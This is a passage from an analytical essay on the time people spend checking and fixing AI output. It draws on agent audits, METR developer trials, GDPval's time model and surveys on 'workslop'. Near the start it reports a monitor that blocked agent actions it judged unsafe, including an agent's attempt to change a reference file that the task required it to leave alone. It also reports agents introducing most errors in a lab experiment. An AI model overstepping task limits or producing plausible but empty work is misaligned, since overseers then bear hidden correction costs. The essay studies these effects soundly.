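The agent also needs a reason to rewind. In these tests, a program checked each submission and reported the first unmet requirement to the agent. Many of the tasks involved operations that are hard to undo, which favours rewinding. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

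The same experiments included a monitor that blocked actions it classified as unsafe. With the monitor, GPT-5.4's success rate was 34.1%, compared with 62.2% when the agent kept going. Some blocks were justified, including one that prevented a change to a reference file the task required the agent to leave alone, but a monitor that can block actions can also prevent a lot of useful work.

### One scientist and a team of agents

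*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare record of a team in which agents did most of the correcting. One scientist used a group of agents to study films of tiny particles at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. A lead agent took instructions from the scientist and passed work to four specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and produced live plots. All of them ran in Claude Code, mainly on Claude Opus 4.8.

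The three experiments took more than 50 hours of active work. Afterwards, Claude Opus 5.5 searched every message between the participants for corrections and traced who had introduced each error, who had caught it and who had reported a fix.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All corrections** | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Introduced by the scientist | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Introduced by the lead agent | 53 | 73 | 64 |
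| Introduced by specialist agents | 24 | 64 | 57 |
| Source not identified | 5 | 16 | 15 |
| Caught by the scientist | 17 | 14 | 26 |
| Caught by the lead agent | 41 | 66 | 69 |
| Caught by specialist agents | 29 | 82 | 48 |
| Fixed by the scientist | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed by the lead agent | 27 | 25 | 22 |
| Fixed by specialist agents | 9 | 31 | 30 |
| Fixed in the message that corrected it | 17 | 31 | 41 |
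| No fix needed | 33 | 67 | 46 |
| No fix recorded | 0 | 8 | 4 |

Over the three experiments, the scientist introduced 5% of the errors and caught 15%. Luthra and colleagues credit the scientist with only one fix, to the program that connected the agents to the instrument. In Schegloff's terms, the scientist started some of the repairs, but the agents completed nearly all of them.

The agents also caught most of the scientist's mistakes, including the wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten. In the second experiment, the lead agent had a smaller context window, and its harness had to condense its history 21 times. The specialists then corrected many of the lead agent's statements about their programs, which may explain why they caught half of all the errors in that experiment.

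The scientist was better placed to see when results made no physical sense. In the third experiment, the agents were supposed to be able to take measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart. The lead agent had confirmed the setting, but the scientist saw on a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The agent that chose the measurements then found and fixed the fault in its program. The scientist also noticed that measurements had drifted towards the wrong type of structure, and that the analysis had assigned directions to particles where the data showed no valid signal.

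The audit counts a misread status message and a flaw in the measurements as one error each. In about a third or more of cases, someone only had to correct a statement, not the code or settings. So although the scientist caught only 15% of the errors, their share of the important ones may have been larger. The audit also can't include errors that nobody caught, or the time the scientist spent looking at plots that turned out to be fine.

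The labels seem reliable enough to support the general pattern. Two OpenAI models checked every chain from an error to its correction and confirmed 84% and 79% of them. But the results come from one expert working with one set of agents on one instrument. Someone who knew less about X-ray scattering might have caught far fewer of the agents' errors and would have had more trouble telling a strange plot from a discovery.

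### What people still have to do

Even when software makes the corrections, people have to decide what counts as an error. Meta's engineers defined Wink's categories from developers' complaints, and Bui wrote OpenDev's instructions after seeing how agents failed. Models can do some of this work. For the tasks used to test AgentRewind, a model wrote the requirements and the programs that checked them, which averaged 379 lines per task. The researchers set the rules for these checks and reviewed the tasks, but did not examine every requirement by hand.

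People also have to handle whatever the software can't. OpenDev returns persistent errors to the user, and someone has to deal with a payment or email that AgentRewind can't reverse. These errors are likely to be harder to correct than the average one, as Bainbridge would have predicted, and they may reach a person who has seen none of the earlier corrections.

Luthra and colleagues suggest leaving routine checks to ordinary software and keeping people for safety decisions and scientific judgment. Which checks count as routine can change. A program could have compared the measured positions with the intended 0.01 mm spacing, but nobody had thought of that check until the scientist noticed the grid. The setting was correct in the log, but it had no effect, which was visible only in the results.

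Agents can also examine plots themselves. In the second experiment, the scientist noticed that one measurement seemed to have an extra peak and pointed the measurement out to the analysis agent. The agent's first program failed to find the peak. The agent then looked at an image of the data, saw roughly where the peak was and wrote a second program that located it. The team used the peak to decide where to measure next.

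## What checking and correcting cost people

Counts of corrections, pushback and discarded code don't show how long people spent checking and correcting. One way to measure the overall effect on people's time is to compare how long similar work takes with and without AI. METR did this with 16 experienced open-source developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025).

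### A trial with experienced developers

The developers worked on large, mature projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited generative AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tools or none, and they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The 246 tasks took two hours on average.

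They took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast even larger savings, of 39% and 38%.

The researchers also labelled what developers were doing in recordings of their screens. In 44 usable recordings of tasks with AI, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. If a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI, it took 119 with it. Review and clean-up could account for over half of the extra time, since 9% of 119 minutes is about 11 minutes. This comparison is incomplete because developers with AI also spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting and doing nothing visible on screen. Some correction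 may also have been labelled as something else, such as testing or writing another prompt after a bad result.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One developer spent at least an hour using AI to try to solve a problem, then discarded all the changes and wrote the code himself.

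The developers were free to work without AI, so they could have avoided the slowdown if they had noticed it. Becker and colleagues think over-optimism kept the developers using AI. Some developers also said working with AI took less effort, so they may have accepted slower work because it was easier, but the evidence on this is unclear.

The result applies to early-2025 tools in a setting that suited people unusually well. The developers knew unwritten facts about their projects that the AI lacked, and they seemed to lose more time on the kinds of task they knew best. Becker and colleagues say that AI could have saved a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

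### The follow-up and its missing tasks

In August 2025, METR started a second experiment with newer AI tools, involving ten of the original developers and 47 new developers. METR (2026) published the results in February. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on how long the tasks took.

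METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made the problem worse.

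Agents also made time harder to measure. A developer might start an agent on one task and work on another while it ran, so it was unclear how much of that time to count toward each task. Some developers never finished tasks they had to do without AI.

METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than its estimates, and that developers in early 2026 were likely benefiting more from AI than a year earlier. But it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The estimates cover total time, so they don't show whether checking had become quicker or AI was saving more time elsewhere.

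### When a first attempt by AI saves time

A model can make many mistakes and still save time if people can check its work quickly enough. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, calculated this trade-off for OpenAI's test of the same name, which uses tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a legal document. In their simplest case, a professional asks a model to do the task, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. Let *M* be the model's time, *R* the review time, *H* the time the professional would need alone, and *w* the chance that the model's work is good enough. Then

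expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

The professional always pays for the review, and pays for the full task only when the model fails. Trying the model first saves time if

*w* > (*M* + *R*)/*H*

Suppose the task takes a person 400 minutes, the review takes 100 and the model's own time is negligible. When the model fails, the person does the task themselves, so using the model saves time on average only if it succeeds more than 25% of the time. At a 10% success rate, the person would average 460 minutes, an hour more than working alone. The average would fall to 300 minutes at 50% and 180 at 80%. If the model never failed, each task would still take 100 minutes of review, so someone who checked everything could work at most four times as fast.

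The numbers in the example are close to the real ones. Across 220 tasks, professionals estimated that they needed 404 minutes on average, and expert graders took 109 minutes to assess a result. The table gives speeds relative to a professional working alone, so a value below 1 means the work was slower than that.

| Model | Work rated better than the professional's | Speed with one try | Speed with repeated tries |
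|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 produced its work 90 times as fast as a professional, but the gain from one try was only 12% after counting review and rework. GPT-4o fell well short of the threshold for a gain, so each further try increased the loss.

The last column assumes that every new try has the same chance of success. That is doubtful, because a model may fail some tasks every time, as GPT-5 did on about a third of METR's tasks near its 50% horizon. Someone who kept asking for another attempt at such a task would spend time reviewing each one and never get a successful result. On the other hand, people can improve their prompts after a failure, and Patwardhan and colleagues expect reviews to get quicker with practice.

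They also set a strict standard for success, since the model's work had to be better than the professional's. Other experts who reviewed GPT-5's losing results most often rated them acceptable but weaker, and rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic. If only that share of GPT-5's failures needed redoing, the expected time would fall from about 360 minutes to about 185. The time a model saves therefore depends heavily on how good the work has to be, as well as on how good the model is.

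### Slow repairs and missed errors

The formula assumes that the professional catches every bad result and can then do the task as quickly as if the model had never tried it. Neither is guaranteed. A bad draft may contain useful parts that shorten the work, but an agent may also have changed files that someone now has to understand and restore. Let *K* be the time needed to put right a bad result, *q* the share of bad results that the reviewer catches, and *L* the time that each missed one costs later. The expected time becomes

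*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)[*qK* + (1 − *q*)*L*]

The table keeps the 400-minute task and the 100-minute review.

| What happens to bad results | Expected time if half the results are good | Success rate needed to save time |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer catches all of them and redoes each in 400 minutes | 300 minutes | 25% |
| Reviewer catches all of them, but each takes 600 minutes to repair | 400 minutes | 50% |
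| Reviewer misses a fifth, and each costs 1,000 minutes later | 360 minutes | 42% |
| Reviewer misses a fifth, and nobody counts the later cost | 260 minutes | 6% |

In the last row, careless checking seems to save time because the reviewer redoes fewer tasks, and the missed errors take up someone else's time or nobody's. A company that records only how fast its staff finish could conclude that almost any model is worth using. GDPval's calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which the paper acknowledges can be very high in some fields. It also leaves out errors in the professional's own work and the time a supervisor would spend reviewing it, and including those would favour the model.

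Checking takes time, so a deadline gives reviewers a reason to check less. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) found that participants in hackathons, where teams build software in a short time, couldn't always check AI output as they intended. Some lacked the time, and some didn't know enough about the subject to judge whether it was right.

### Why checking is hard work

In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, explains why people find this work difficult. She links the term "verification burden" to a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems. The Kansas Press Association republished her article from The Conversation.

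It is usually much harder to know when to stop checking a report than when to stop writing one, because the checker doesn't know whether it contains an error, where an error might be or what it would look like. Finding an error also starts a new round of correcting and rechecking. If the report is sound, the checker may have nothing to show for the time. Feigh traces part of the problem to a situation the engineer David Woods described in 1985, in which automation takes over practical control of a task but a person, much like Bainbridge's operators, remains responsible for the result.

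An engineer interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said AI had not reduced the mental load, because being accountable for the code meant reading the output line by line, and the ability to do more brought pressure to do so.

Better models could also make the remaining errors harder to catch. Feigh compares checking AI output to airport security, where screeners are more likely to miss a threat if threats are rare. In a hypothetical example, a model improves from 20 bad results in 100 to five, but the share its reviewer catches falls from 80% to 40% because bad results are now rare. The model's errors would fall by three quarters, while the number missed would fall only from four to three.

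Feigh's evidence comes mostly from older research on memory, automation and attention, so it supports the mechanism better than it supports any particular number of hours. She writes that the studies she cites do not establish a universal verification "tax", and she acknowledges real productivity gains in office work. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, took her article as grounds for calling AI more trouble than it is worth, which goes well beyond what she claims. Feigh also writes that completion times in METR's first trial rose when the work included a verification step, but the trial had no separate verification step. It compared tasks with and without access to AI.

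### Work passed to colleagues

When someone skips a check, someone else often has to deal with the result. *AI Debt* compares unchecked AI output to a loan that one person takes out and another repays. Researchers at BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab use the term "workslop" for AI output that looks like good work but lacks substance. They surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online in August and September 2025. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, 40% had received workslop in the past month, and each case took about two hours to deal with. The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions* adds that respondents classed 15.4% of the work content they received as workslop. About 40% of the workslop came from colleagues at the same level, and 18% went from staff to their managers.

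BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 per employee per month, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. These figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the 40% who received workslop, since 4,000 people at $186 a month comes to $8.9 million a year. Applied to all 10,000, the total would be over $22 million.

The two-hour figure also overstates the time lost to AI, because people send each other poor work even without it. One of the researchers told AB magazine, a publication for accountants, that recipients spent only about 20 minutes longer than if the sender hadn't used AI. On that basis, the extra cost to the company would be about $1.5 million, a sixth of the headline figure.

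Even that figure omits the time senders saved. If someone saves an hour by sending an unchecked report and one colleague spends an extra 20 minutes on it, the company saves 40 minutes overall, though the colleague is worse off. If five colleagues each spend an extra 20 minutes, the company loses 40 minutes. The survey can't show which is more common. Its respondents also had to judge whether AI had produced the poor work, and BetterUp sells coaching as a remedy.

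Software teams may have a similar problem. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per batch of changes had grown several times faster than those gains. Because these are growth rates, they don't show whether the extra work outweighs the gains. If a developer gains 10% on 100 hours of work and a colleague's five hours of review grow by 50%, the gain is ten hours and the extra review is only two and a half. Still, someone measuring only the developer's output would miss the growth in review time, bugs and incidents. METR's first trial also left out some of this work. It included the time developers spent on changes after a colleague reviewed their code, but not the colleague's time.

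Some companies also pay outsiders to fix AI output. *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers* (Southern, 2026) reports rising demand for AI clean-up work on freelance marketplaces.

### Hours that workers report

Surveys give larger and more precise-sounding figures for the time people spend checking. One of the most quoted figures comes from Glean, which sells AI software to companies. People Matters reports that workers in Glean's survey spent an average of 6.4 hours a week on "botsitting". Rawveg's blog post *Botsitting* gives the sample as 6,000 office workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia.

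Glean's figure of 6.4 hours a week includes time spent giving the AI context as well as reviewing and correcting its output. People also have to explain a task when they delegate it to a colleague, so not all of that time is due to AI errors. Workers said they spent 37% of their AI-related time supervising, reviewing and correcting, 36% producing work with AI, and 27% learning or building tools. If the 37% covers the same work as the 6.4 hours, respondents spent about 17 hours a week on AI, including about six hours producing work with it.

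Another survey, apparently by the document-software company Foxit, asked about time saved as well as time spent checking. BriefGlance's *AI Productivity Promise a Myth?* (2026) reports that executives gained a net 16 minutes a week, while other users lost 14 minutes. The executives' gain is the difference between 4.6 hours saved and 4 hours 20 minutes spent reviewing. It would disappear if they had overestimated the time saved by 6%, and few people can estimate a week's work that closely from memory.

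Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* cites a much higher figure from the accounting-software company Sage, perhaps 15 or more hours of checking a week. The surveys differ so much in their definitions and respondents that an average of them would mean little.

METR's first trial gives a good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much time AI saves them, because the developers in it were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. They were better at judging how long tasks would take, and their forecasts had correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. A worker may therefore give a reasonable estimate of the time spent correcting a report, but have little idea whether writing it by hand would have taken longer, which they need to know to estimate the net savings.

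### Who saves time

Evidence from 2026 that AI saves time even after review is encouraging but limited. METR's returning developers probably saved time, even counting the time they spent checking and fixing the AI's work. Foxit's executives reported a small gain, and Faros AI's developers got more done individually, but in both cases other people may have done some of the checking. An executive who passes on an AI summary saves time even if an assistant then has to verify it. Feigh mentions an executive assistant who uses AI to draft itineraries and briefings and now sets aside time to check them thoroughly.

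*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) also predicts a lighter burden in software engineering, where automated tests do much of the checking, than in fields such as healthcare. Tests can make *R* in the formula much smaller, but only for the errors they cover. Most of the problems in Tang's coding logs involved the AI breaking instructions or misreading what the user wanted, and a person usually still has to find those errors.

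People may also save the most time on the tasks they are least able to check. Developers in METR's first trial found AI most useful for unfamiliar work. One used it to set up Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a developer saves changes to a project's history. He estimated that the job would have taken three more hours without AI, but he had never used Git hooks before, so he had no experience to judge the result by.
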